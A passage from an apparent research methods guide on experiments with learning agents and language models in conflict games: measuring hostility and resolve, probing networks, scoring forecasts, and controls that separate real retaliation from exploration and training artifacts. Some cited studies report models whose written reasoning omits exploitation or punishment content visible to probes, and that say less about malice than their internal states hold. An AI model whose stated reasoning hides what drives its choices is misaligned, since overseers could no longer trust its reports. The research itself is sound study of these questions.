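The greedy opponent had held back only because it overestimated the weak defender. Once it learns that the defender is weak, attacking is worth 1.30 and restraint 1, so it attacks. This is not a deterrence failure, because the opponent has not misread anything. An experimenter who tests only weak defenders might conclude that openness is dangerous with greedy opponents, when the danger comes from the defender's weakness, which openness reveals.

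The defender's observations also matter if it can adapt. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's deterrence game, the defender sometimes mistakes peace for an attack. If it retaliated every time, the attacker would never attack, so every apparent attack would be a false alarm and the defender would have no reason to retaliate. In equilibrium, the attacker therefore attacks occasionally, and the defender sometimes does not retaliate against an apparent attack. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1 for the defender, the attacker attacks 2.4% of the time if one peaceful move in 20 looks hostile, and 5.9% if one in eight does. Noise can thus produce conflict between adaptive agents whose beliefs are all correct.

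The noise needs limits, because accidental strikes add to the chance of a first strike, and the security-seeking opponent does better by attacking once that chance exceeds 0.24. One accidental strike in eight rounds leaves restraint as the better choice, but one in four does not. Noise that flips one response in eight would also make a defender that means to resist 70% of the time do so only 65% of the time. The experimenter should use the same noise level for both postures and count the opponent's intended attacks, since some of the executed ones will be accidents. Exploration during training also adds random moves, so the noise treatment is easiest to interpret with a frozen policy.

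For reinforcement-learning agents, the simplest method is to give every agent an input for the intended move, set it to a neutral value when intentions are hidden, and add a signal that shows which condition applies. One policy can then train on both conditions. The manipulation check, adapted from Rand and colleagues, compares the opponent's responses to accidental and deliberate strikes by the defender. The test must include some defenders that strike on purpose, because the defender in the basic design never does. An opponent that responds to both kinds of strike in the same way has not learned to use the information, and its attacks provide little evidence about whether revealing intentions works.

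## Measuring attributed hostility and perceived weakness

The worked example assigned each opponent its beliefs about the defender. A real experiment has to measure them, because an attack alone is weak evidence of what the opponent expected. An opponent that attacks a firm defender may have acted out of fear, envy or habit.

### Two scales, each with a true value

Attributed hostility (*a* in the worked example, the chance of a first strike) and perceived resolve (*r*, the chance of resistance) need separate measures. A single question such as "How threatening is the defender?" mixes the two, because a defender can seem threatening by being malicious or strong. The firm posture in the example raised both numbers, so a threat rating would have gone up for both types of opponent, even though firmness provoked one and deterred the other.

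An agent can also be wrong on both scales at once. Suppose an opponent thinks a defender is fairly likely to strike (*a* = 0.3) but unlikely to resist (*r* = 0.1). With the payoffs of the worked example, both a security-seeking opponent and a greedy one attack. The security-seeking opponent stops if it learns the defender will never strike first, and the greedy one stops if it learns the defender resists seven times in ten. An experimenter who measured only hostility would see the same high value for both opponents and might call both attacks spiral failures.

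A belief is a misreading only if it is false, and the experimenter can check this because they wrote the defender's program. If the defender never strikes first, *a* = 0.3 is an overestimate. If a greedy defender strikes three times in ten, the same belief is correct. Execution noise can cause accidental strikes, so the question put to the opponent should specify whether these count.

A second useful standard is the belief that a perfect reasoner would have formed from what the opponent saw. In the earlier population where 30% of armed defenders were greedy, an opponent that put *a* at 0.3 for a harmless armed defender was wrong about that defender but had reasoned perfectly. Comparing an opponent's belief with both standards separates errors caused by poor information from errors caused by poor reasoning.

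*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) gives an example of why the truth matters. A small open-weight language model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies without knowing which one it faced. After each sentence of its written reasoning, the researchers asked which strategy the other player was using and what the model would do, and recorded the probability of each answer. The table shows the average probabilities at the end of the reasoning for two of the strategies.

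| Other player's strategy | Probability on the true strategy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 21–30 | Probability of defecting, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The model became more aggressive toward both the unconditional cooperator and the tit-for-tat player. It correctly inferred that the unconditional cooperator would never retaliate, and exploited it. That is not a deterrence failure, because the other player really was weak. The tit-for-tat player's defections copied the model's own, but the model increasingly inferred from them that it was facing a player that always defects. This is the kind of false belief that drives a spiral, but fear was not the model's only reason to defect, because the prisoner's dilemma also rewards defecting against a cooperator.

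A third strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Before that first defection, it behaves exactly like unconditional cooperation. A player that defects because it expects no retaliation has underestimated the other's resolve.

### Reactions to an accident

The simplest measure works with any kind of agent and doesn't require questioning it. The program makes the defender strike by accident, and the experimenter counts how often the opponent retaliates. For the prisoner's dilemma, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines retaliation as defecting in the round right after the other player defects, and forgiveness as cooperating in that round. A player's forgivingness is the share of the other player's defections that it forgives.

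Some opponents attack whatever happens, so the retaliation rate after an accident should be compared with the attack rate after a peaceful round. If an opponent attacks in 50% of rounds after an accident and in 45% after a peaceful round, the accident accounts for only five percentage points. To measure perceived resolve the same way, the experimenter can make the defender fail to resist one raid and check whether attacks become more common afterwards. A scripted third agent should carry out that raid, so that security-seeking opponents, which seldom attack, also see the lapse. The program should then return the stolen goods, or the defender will be poorer as well as apparently weaker.

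Even with a good comparison, a hostile response may reflect what the agent expects the other player to do as much as a wish to punish it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents repeatedly chose numbers that determined their profits. In round 6, the program set the other player's number to 5.625, a betrayal, and the agent answered with 5.0. Its most profitable reply would have been about 4.69, and the researchers interpreted the difference as punishment. But two purely self-interested players would also settle at 5 in this game, so the agent may only have expected the other player to keep competing. When the program lowered the other player's number to 2.5 in the next round, the agent returned to 3.75, which the researchers interpreted as restored trust.

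Retaliation is also sometimes the right choice. Mahadew and Shock criticise fixed rules of forgiveness for ignoring how much forgiveness the evidence warrants, and a raw retaliation rate has the same flaw. In the earlier example with noise of one in eight, a player that was 90% sure of the other's good intentions had reason to attack after one defection. A player that was 95% sure should put the chance of hostile intent at only 0.27 after the same defection, below the limit of one third, and forgive. The experimenter therefore needs to know what each player believed beforehand to tell whether its retaliation was a sound decision or an overreaction.

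### Scored forecasts

If the opponent can answer questions, experimenters can ask it to forecast the defender's behaviour. Its estimate of how likely the defender is to strike next round if left alone measures attributed hostility. Its estimate of how likely the defender is to resist if attacked measures perceived weakness, with a lower estimate indicating greater weakness. Some crisis simulations already require such a forecast before every move.

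A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For a defender that resists seven times in ten, a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.57 on average, a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, and the perfect forecast of 0.7 still scores 0.21, because the outcomes are partly chance. Since the experimenter knows the true probability, comparing the forecast with that instead removes the effect of chance, and the scores become 0.36, 0.04 and 0. The experimenter can then also score the resistance forecasts of an opponent that never attacks, which produces no outcomes to compare them with.

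The score also needs a baseline. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), one set of GPT-5.4's reports about an opponent's beliefs had a mean squared error of 0.027, while giving the same number every time would have had an error of 0.013. These correspond to typical misses of about 16 and 11 percentage points. Likewise, an opponent that always puts the defender's chance of striking at 0.15 could score well while ignoring the defender's posture. The forecasts should be accurate on average and also change when the posture changes.

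If the defender has more than two options, a single probability can't fully describe what an opponent expects it to do. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) gave each participant 17 tokens, one for every other person in the session, to spread over 20 ranges of possible choices. An experimenter could ask an opponent to spread tokens over the number of weapons the defender might buy, which would distinguish an opponent that is sure of a small build-up from one that thinks a large one is possible.

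### Reading a learning agent's internal state

Reinforcement-learning agents usually cannot answer questions, so researchers have looked for other ways to identify their beliefs. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to observe other agents in grid worlds and predict what they would do next. To create false beliefs, they sometimes swapped objects' positions when an agent reached an intermediate goal. If the agent could not see the swap, it acted as though nothing had moved, and the observer network learned to predict this kind of mistake. In a further test, they also trained the network to predict the agents' beliefs, using an extra output in each agent that estimated where the objects were.

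An observer like this could estimate whether an opponent thinks the defender is dangerous. But if it bases the estimate only on the opponent's attacks, using the estimate to explain those attacks is circular. Later researchers have instead examined the agent's network directly. They freeze the policy, record the network's activations at each step, and train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something about the other agent from a weighted sum of those activations.

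Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used probes to test whether an agent trained on a cooking game represented its partners' abilities. The agent had a memory and worked with partners that were fast at some tasks and slow at others, but it was not directly rewarded for tracking their abilities. At the start of an episode, the probes recovered the partners' speeds no better than a baseline trained on random data, but they improved as the agent watched a partner work. The probes did much worse on an agent that trained with equally varied partners but had no control over which task its partner did.

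An agent is less likely to keep track of something it can do nothing about. An opponent trained without any way to attack or protect itself might represent little about the defender's hostility, and if a probe then found nothing, that would be a result of the training. Each type of opponent therefore needs some training episodes in which the defender's intentions affect its best move.

A probe also has to outperform a guess based on public information. *IRumAI* (2026) trained a probe to recover an opponent's hidden cards from the network of a rummy-playing agent. When each method picked the 13 cards most likely to be in the opponent's hand, the probe found 9.9 percentage points more of the actual cards than simple card counting did. For hostility, the baseline should be a classifier given only public facts, such as whether the defender is armed and how often it has fired.

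The choice of training examples matters most. If the experimenter trains a probe on every defender, labelled dangerous or harmless, the probe will learn whatever separates the two groups, including signs that the agent's own policy ignores, and it will learn to discount the weapons of harmless armed defenders. It will then classify those defenders correctly even when the agent misreads them, which hides the misreading. The experimenter should train the probe only on clear cases, such as defenders that strike often and defenders that never strike, and then apply it to the harmless armed defenders. If the probe puts them close to the dangerous ones, the agent's network is treating them as dangerous. A second probe, for perceived resolve, should be trained on defenders that nearly always resist and defenders that nearly always give way, with both groups striking equally often.

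Another solution is to build an agent whose beliefs need no decoding. The agent in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) keeps explicit probabilities that each partner is trusting, neutral or hostile, and separate probabilities that the partner is a cooperator, a reciprocator, an exploiter or random. The first set measures attributed hostility directly. The second approximates perceived resolve, because a reciprocator responds in kind and a cooperator does not. The drawback is that the agent can only hold beliefs its designer included.

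### Questionnaires for people

Psychologists call the tendency to see hostile intent in other people's actions *hostile attribution bias*. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) sorts the existing measures into three kinds. The first is personality inventories, which measure general attitudes. An example is the Cook-Medley Hostility Scale, which has 50 true-or-false statements. The second kind uses ambiguous faces or short clips of laughter. The third kind presents a whole situation, and people explain why the other person acted that way.

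The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire belongs to the third kind and suits experiments with agents best. It has 15 short stories in which something unpleasant happens, such as a group of teenagers laughing as you walk past. The act is clearly deliberate in five stories, accidental in five, and of unclear intent in five. After each story, people rate how deliberate the act was, how angry they feel and how much they blame the other person. They also write why the person did it and how they would respond, and trained raters score each answer separately.

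The deliberate stories serve as a control. In the data that Lyu and colleagues used, people with traumatic brain injuries attributed more hostility than healthy people in the ambiguous stories (1.97 against 1.69) and the accidental ones (1.29 against 1.11), but the two groups barely differed in the deliberate stories (2.42 against 2.35). Similarly, an opponent that misreads the defender should judge clear attacks as others do and attribute more hostility only when the evidence is weak.

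Scoring the written answers by hand takes time, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on half of the answers and tested them on the rest. Scores from the better model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, correlated at 0.93 with the average human hostility score, while the two human raters' scores correlated at about 0.87 with each other. The model's correlation with human scores was lower on answers from a separate group of students, and lowest for planned responses to ambiguous stories (0.54). The human raters also agreed less on those responses (0.78), so this material is probably the hardest to score. An experiment on misreadings will contain a lot of it, so people should still check a sample of the model's scores.

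The questionnaire has no scale for perceived weakness, so experimenters have to write one. They could describe a driver who backs up to let you pass on a narrow road, and ask whether the driver would do so again if you blocked the road on purpose. As with hostility, some versions should make the answer obvious, for example by saying that the driver always backs up or that the brakes had failed.

### What language models say and what their networks contain

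With language models, an experimenter can collect ratings and free text and train probes. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares the three. In its main scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services that were never provided, and either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, rated how much each of four motives explained the doctor's choice: duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague.

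On a six-point scale, the model rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. When the doctor reported the fraud, four Claude models, whose internal states outside researchers cannot read, also rated the wish to harm lower than people did.

Low ratings could mean that a model detects malice but doesn't report it. To test this, Wu and Shi trained probes on short texts about 70 everyday events, each in versions that stated a different motive. They then applied the probes to the doctor's story just before the model gave its rating. On a scale where 0 is texts that state duty and 1 is texts that state a wish to harm, the probe gave 0.10 when the doctor reported to the clinic and 0.16 when he went to the authorities. The model's ratings, on the same scale, were −0.02 and 0.01. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the probes detected no suspicion that was missing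 from the ratings.

For the kinder motives, the ratings were higher than the probe readings. When the doctor reported to the clinic, concern for others was 0.79 in the ratings and 0.05 in the probe. If models do the same in conflicts, a high rating of the defender's good intentions will be a poor measure of how little hostility the models see in the defender, so the experimenter should ask about hostile intent directly.

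The gap between the model and people was larger in free text. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5 to 16.3% of people's explanations, depending on what the employee did, named a hostile motive such as revenge, compared with 0 to 1% of the model's completions. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55 and 93%. A sentence of similar length about moving an armchair left it at 0 to 7%, so the increase came from the grudge rather than the extra text.

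These stories are about whistleblowing, and the results may differ for a conflict. Someone who reports a fraud has an obvious good reason, whereas a neighbour who buys weapons may not. The model was also judging a stranger's conduct toward someone else, with nothing at stake for itself. Because the doctor is fictional, nobody can say whether the people or the models were right about him.

Two lessons probably carry over. An agent's background text can have the same effect as the grudge sentence, so firm and conciliatory defenders must have the same history of rivalry. A measure that starts near zero has little room to fall, so free text alone could miss the effect of a conciliatory posture that makes the defender look more harmless.

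Probes and reports do not always agree this well. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested three open models on hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's strategy or its secret card. Probes were more accurate than the models' own answers on four of the five facts. Classifiers that saw only the raw game history came close to the probes on the opponent's strategy but stayed near chance on facts that took more reasoning to work out.

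Over longer games, the beliefs recovered by the probes responded less and less to new evidence. In one of the models, the probes could also recover the opponent's first and latest moves more easily than those in between. An agent might therefore give its opponent's early accident or concession more weight than it deserves. Measuring the agent's beliefs only at the end would not show when the mistake began.

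### Sensitivity and bias

An average rating does not show whether an agent can tell dangerous parties from harmless ones or simply suspects everyone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Take a defender that chooses its own posture and has to judge each opponent as hostile or peaceful. Suppose it calls 80% of greedy opponents hostile, and also 40% of security-seeking ones. Write *H* for the first share and *F* for the second. The two measures are:

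- sensitivity, *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*);
- criterion, *c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

Here *z* converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 40% gives −0.25. Sensitivity is therefore 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, and the criterion is −½ × (0.84 − 0.25), or −0.29 with unrounded inputs. A sensitivity of 0 would mean that the defender cannot tell the two types apart. A negative criterion means that the defender leans toward "hostile", and a positive one means that it leans toward "peaceful".

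A defender that mistakes a security-seeking opponent for a hostile one is likely to turn firm, which may cause a spiral failure by frightening the opponent into attacking. A defender that mistakes a greedy opponent for a peaceful one is likely to make concessions, which may cause a deterrence failure if the opponent takes them for weakness.

| Defender | Greedy opponents called peaceful | Security-seeking opponents called hostile | *d*′ | *c* |
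|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 20% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Trusting | 40% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Better judge | 10% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

The suspicious defender risks more spiral failures and the trusting one more deterrence failures, though they distinguish the two types of opponent equally well. Telling the suspicious defender to be more trusting would reduce its spiral failures but increase its deterrence failures. Reducing both requires higher sensitivity, which could come from better evidence about the opponent or better use of that evidence.

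Leaning toward suspicion can be reasonable. If the two types of opponent are equally common, a criterion of −0.29 is the best choice for a defender with this sensitivity when missing a greedy opponent is about 1.4 times as bad for the defender as threatening a peaceful one. If only one opponent in ten is greedy, missing one would have to be about 12 times as bad. So before calling a criterion biased, the experimenter has to know how common each type is and how bad each mistake is for the defender.

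Perceived resolve is recorded in a separate table. The experimenter asks the opponent whether each defender will resist, then compares its answers for defenders that resist 70% of the time with its answers for those that resist 10% of the time. An opponent that underestimates the stronger defenders is prone to deterrence failures, however well it judges hostility. In small experiments, a share may be exactly 0 or 100%, which makes *z* infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the total.

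### Questions that change the answer

Asking an agent whether its neighbour is hostile suggests that it might be. The grudge sentence shows how much one line of text can change a language model's explanations, and Sobotka and colleagues found a related effect on actions. When they wrote the beliefs recovered by the probes into the prompt, the models' choices changed a great deal, though their payoffs did not consistently improve. An agent that has just written "I think there is a 60% chance that the defender is hostile" may choose differently because that sentence is now in its context.

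The safest method is to question a copy of the agent. The program saves the text the agent has seen so far, adds the question to a copy, records the answer and discards the copy. The game then continues from the saved text. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did something similar by cutting the model's reasoning at different points and attaching their questions to the cut version. The experimenter can also ask for a forecast of each possible move, without using words such as "hostile" or "threat", and run some games with no questions. If attacks are more common in the games with questions, the questions are affecting the result.

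Reinforcement-learning agents have a similar problem, because training an extra output to forecast the defender's strikes also changes the network that chooses the actions. Training a probe after the policy is frozen avoids this.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

An opponent may say that it attacked because the defender looked dangerous when something else drove the choice. One can check whether its moves make sense given its stated beliefs. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) did this in card and board games with hidden information, comparing each move with the best reply to the model's stated belief and with chance. The models did not follow their stated beliefs more consistently when those beliefs were more accurate, so an accurate forecast does not guarantee that the forecast guided the move.

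Sobotka and colleagues also found that models acted on only part of the usable information about their opponents in their own networks. In about 95% of games, a player that made the best reply to the beliefs in the model's network would have earned more than the model did.

Agents can also mispredict their own behaviour. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), language models forecast how much money they would send to another player in a trust game and then played it. Their errors grew as they looked further ahead, from one round to six. Experimenters should therefore not rely on an opponent's early promise that it will only fight back if attacked. *From Apology to Action* (2026) has a useful approach to such statements. It examines whether the reason an agent gives for apologising fits its next move, without trying to establish whether the apology is sincere.

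An agent's written reasoning can leave out relevant content. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that translates a network's internal activity into the words it is closest to producing. Words related to exploitation appeared in the internal activity but not in the reasoning in about 74% of rounds, and words related to punishment did so in about 71%. The exploitation words are hard to interpret, because "exploit" fits both an agent that fears being exploited and one that plans to exploit someone else. They were most common against the random player and the unconditional cooperator, the easiest players to exploit. Counting them as signs of fear could lead researchers to mistake greed for a spiral failure.

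The strongest check is to change the belief and see whether the choice changes. When *Beyond Successful Play* gave GPT-5.4 the correct belief about its opponent, the share of its decisions that matched the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. Experimenters can also push a network's internal activity toward a different belief, but this method is less precise. Sobotka and colleagues used it to move models' play toward the intended strategy in about 70% of trials of a simple repeated game, where chance would give 50%. When Wu and Shi used it to raise the wish to harm, ratings of self-interest also rose.

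The correct-beliefs arm of the crossover experiment is a simpler way to do this. Suppose the opponent says it attacked because the defender looked weak. If it attacks just as often once it accepts that the defender resists seven times in ten, perceived weakness was not the cause.

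## Telling real retaliation from side effects of learning

Two learning agents can attack each other for thousands of rounds even though neither has misjudged the other. They try random moves, change while their partners are still learning from them, and act on estimates that may be out of date. Any of these behaviors can produce strikes and counter-strikes that look like a spiral failure. Neither reassurance nor firmness would end such a conflict, because it does not depend on how either agent interprets the other's posture.

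### How one random move starts a feud

Many learners use ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. Because the random pick is sometimes the highest-rated action, an agent with two actions takes the lower-rated one with probability ε/2, as Barfuss and Meylahn note in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022). With 5% exploration, the agent flips only 2.5% of its moves, so deliberately imposed noise matches it if it also flips 2.5%.

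If two tit-for-tat players both begin by cooperating and 5% of each player's moves flip, both moves are played as intended with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, so the first error comes after about 10 rounds on average (1/0.0975). With 5% exploration, which flips 2.5% of moves, the first error comes after about 20 rounds.

Suppose the error makes A defect. In the next round B copies the defection while A copies B's cooperation, and they keep swapping roles until one of them errs again. That second error is as likely to leave both defecting as to restore mutual cooperation. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four outcomes, including mutual cooperation, because the chances of reaching any given outcome from the four possible previous outcomes add up to one, so only an even split is stable.

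The error rate affects only how fast the pair gets there. If a share *e* of moves flips, the chance of mutual cooperation in round *t* is

[(1 + (1 − 2*e*)ᵗ) / 2]²

If two tit-for-tat players start by cooperating and each makes the wrong move with probability *e* = 0.05, the chance that both cooperate is 90% in the first round, 45% in the tenth, 31% in the twentieth and 25% by the fiftieth. The same 25% follows from the noisy game in Hao, Rong and Zhou's *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014), where players sometimes see the wrong move instead of making it. Mahadew and Shock credit Molander with showing in 1985 that arbitrarily small error rates can make tit-for-tat collapse.

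When a feud between tit-for-tat players starts from errors in the moves themselves, neither player has misread the other. Each responds to what its partner actually did, without estimating the partner's aims.

How well players recover from an error depends on the rule they follow. Under the version of grim trigger that looks back one round, a player cooperates only if both cooperated last time. After an error, both defect until both err in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds when 5% of moves flip. Under win-stay lose-shift, both players defect once after an error and then return to cooperation.

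| Rule both players follow | Rounds of mutual cooperation, 2.5% of moves flipped | 5% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 25% |
| Grim trigger | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 90% | 82% |

### Lessons that outlast their cause

Exploration can also teach an opponent to attack. Suppose the defender's policy, without exploration, is never to strike first and to resist 70% of attacks. Early in training it explores at a rate of 50%, so it strikes by accident in a quarter of rounds and resists only 60% of attacks. For the security-seeking opponent of the worked example, restraint is then worth −0.25 and attack −0.10, so it correctly learns to attack.

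Later the defender stops exploring. Restraint is now worth 1 to the opponent and attack −0.20, but the opponent may never learn this. In Q-learning, the most common method in these studies, an agent keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards for each action in each situation. After each step it updates only the entry for the action it took. An opponent that always attacks therefore never updates its estimate for restraint, which stays at −0.25. With a learning rate of 0.15, and ignoring future rewards, a single peaceful round would raise that estimate to −0.06 and end the attacks. An opponent that still explores at 5% will hold back about once in 40 rounds, but one whose exploration has fallen to zero will never hold back.

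Agents with neural networks often train on stored past steps, which causes a similar delay. If a defender used to strike one round in four but has stopped, and half of the stored steps come from before it stopped, the strike rate in the stored steps is still one in eight.

The opponent's expectation is false by this point, but no defensive move caused it. The opponent would attack a conciliatory defender as readily as a firm one, unless the two postures were linked to different amounts of exploration. If firm defenders come from earlier in training than conciliatory ones, stale estimates could produce what looks like a spiral failure.

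### Independent learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A partner that keeps learning also changes the problem an agent is trying to solve. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against each other. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had trouble with another learner, partly for this reason. Agents with longer histories, lookup tables instead of recurrent networks, and longer exploration schedules did best.

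Constant change does not always lead to conflict. Barfuss and Meylahn studied a close relative of Q-learning in which agents remember one round. When both agents use the same rule and explore little, only always defecting, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are stable; tit-for-tat is not. When each agent followed the average direction of its learning updates, with no randomness, at most 40 to 50% of starting points led to win-stay lose-shift. With ordinary random fluctuations, the share rose to more than 80%. They hypothesize that fluctuations knock pairs out of the less stable rules, and that pairs then collect in the most stable one.

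That took about a million steps when agents updated after every round and about 100,000 when they updated in batches. A run that stops early may therefore show a conflict that more training would have ended.

Settings unrelated to an agent's aims can determine which rule wins. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), smaller learning steps and less exploration made cooperation more likely. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) kept exploration constant, so their agents kept moving between rules. They measured the share of time agents spent in each rule and derived a formula for when win-stay lose-shift should outlast constant defection.

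Suppose each agent gets 0.8 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for mutual defection, 1 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. According to the formula, agents should mostly cooperate when the discount factor is above 0.54 if they explore at 10%, and above 0.71 if they explore at 20%. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.6 should then mostly cooperate at 10% exploration and mostly defect at 20%, even though the payoffs are the same. The formula is a heuristic, but it classified simulated outcomes well, scoring 0.85 to 0.95 on a measure where always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

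*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in 12 versions of the game. With standard settings, the Q-learners cooperated less than people in all 12, and significantly less in eight. Some pairs of Q-learners learned to cooperate only if both players had defected in the previous round, a rule that nobody had documented before. Two agents that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection forever. Someone reading the log might look for a provocation behind each return to defection. The rule disappeared when the researchers rematched agents within larger groups during training, and grim trigger became common instead.

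### Learners that anticipate each other

Independent learners treat their partner as a fixed part of the world. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, dropped that assumption with a method called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂) the first agent's expected return. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise *V*₁ as things stand. A LOLA learner adjusts it to raise

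*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, so the agent takes into account what its own conduct will teach the partner.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that paid −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, pairs of ordinary learners ended up earning −1.98 each per round, and pairs of LOLA learners −1.06. The LOLA pairs mostly learned tit-for-tat. In a grid-world game where taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points, ordinary learners took every coin they could, while about 80% of the coins LOLA learners took were their own colour. That share dropped to about 60% when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour. Foerster and colleagues refitted that estimate to the most recent data, which also guards against stale experience.

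If ordinary learners fight and LOLA learners in the same game don't, the ordinary ones probably fought because they ignored each other's learning. But LOLA complicates a crossover experiment, because a LOLA agent may strike to change what its partner learns rather than because it fears the partner or doubts its resolve. Also, if both partners learn tit-for-tat, random errors will lower their average payoff to −1.5 in the long run.

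*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) notes that cooperative equilibria exist in the repeated game but that self-interested learners rarely find them. Its agents, like those in the simplest LOLA tests, have policies that consist of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An experimenter can read how strongly an agent retaliates from these probabilities, but larger policies need behavioural tests.

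### Five controls

Such tests have been debated most fully for pricing algorithms, where undercutting a rival resembles an attack. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that Q-learning agents learned to keep prices high. They concluded that the agents sustained these prices by punishing undercutting for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the result with 1,024 pairs of agents and then tested the punishment directly. Their tests can also be applied to strikes and raids.

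| Control | Pattern that points to a side effect of learning |
|---|---|
| Freeze both policies and switch exploration off | The fighting stops |
| Train against a fixed partner | The opponent fights a defender that is still learning but not a frozen copy of it |
| Pair agents from separate training runs | Retaliation appears only between agents that trained together |
| Force a single provocation | A gift or a harmless move draws the same response as a strike |
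| Run a placebo | Attacks continue although there is nothing to misread |

### Freezing the policies

Freezing both policies with exploration off removes both random moves and continuing updates. If the fighting stops, the experimenter can switch exploration back on and leave learning off. If the fighting then returns, random moves are keeping it going, and if it doesn't, the updates were.

The frozen runs should start from several positions, including ones that follow a recent strike, because the starting position affects the outcome. Two frozen tit-for-tat players that begin in peace stay at peace forever, but if one defects at the start, they take turns defecting forever. The experimenter should also freeze copies from several points in training, since the learners in Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations kept changing rules no matter how long they trained.

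If a conflict continues after learning is frozen, it is part of the policy. But the policy may rest on estimates from a period when the defender behaved differently, so freezing cannot be the only control.

### Changing the partner

The second control matters when the defender learns too, since the scripted defender in the basic design is already a fixed partner. The experimenter freezes the trained defender and trains a new opponent against it from scratch. If the new opponent leaves the defender alone but the original attacks it, the original probably learned to attack an earlier version of the defender. In a related result, Mahadew and Shock found that their agents' cooperation collapsed under noise when they played each other but not when they played tit-for-tat.

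Pairing agents from separate runs shows whether an agent's behaviour carries over to new partners or depends on the one it trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso scored prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. With learning turned off, agents averaged 0.67 with their training partners and 0.13 with agents from other runs, although all had trained under the same rules. Calvano and colleagues had earlier rematched agents that kept learning, and the agents' extra profits fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20% before partly recovering.

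Ten training runs give ten original pairs and 90 possible pairings of an opponent with a defender from another run. If an opponent attacks the firm defender it trained with, but not firm defenders from other runs that strike and resist just as often, it is responding to some habit of its old partner. Like the pricing agents, agents from different runs may fight more simply because they share no routine, so extra fighting doesn't by itself show that they expect hostility.

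Unfamiliar partners can also produce what looks like a deterrence failure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired their frozen agents with a scripted rival that kept its price high until undercut, then charged a low price forever. Of 2,048 agents, 1,577 undercut it within four rounds and never returned to cooperation. The agents had never met such a rival in training and had no reason to have learned how it would respond, so their undercutting isn't good evidence that they underestimated its resolve.

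### Forcing a single provocation

The forced accident that measures attributed hostility also works as a control if the policies are frozen and the program forces harmless moves as well as hostile ones. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent to cut its price for one round, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and 98% of pairs then returned to their earlier pattern. The rival's price also fell in 960 pairs when they forced the agent to raise its price, which benefits the rival. The response to the cut may therefore not have been retaliation, even though it looked like punishment followed by forgiveness. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found price wars after both cuts and rises.

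The return to high prices also has a mechanical explanation. Each agent responds only to the last pair of prices, and there are only 225 possible pairs, so two frozen policies must eventually repeat themselves. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, all 225 starting points led to the same cycle, so the agents would have returned to it after any disturbance. Training also concentrates on a small set of prices as exploration fades. Table entries for the other prices keep their starting values or are updated only a few times, so a forced move can put agents in situations where their responses are close to arbitrary.

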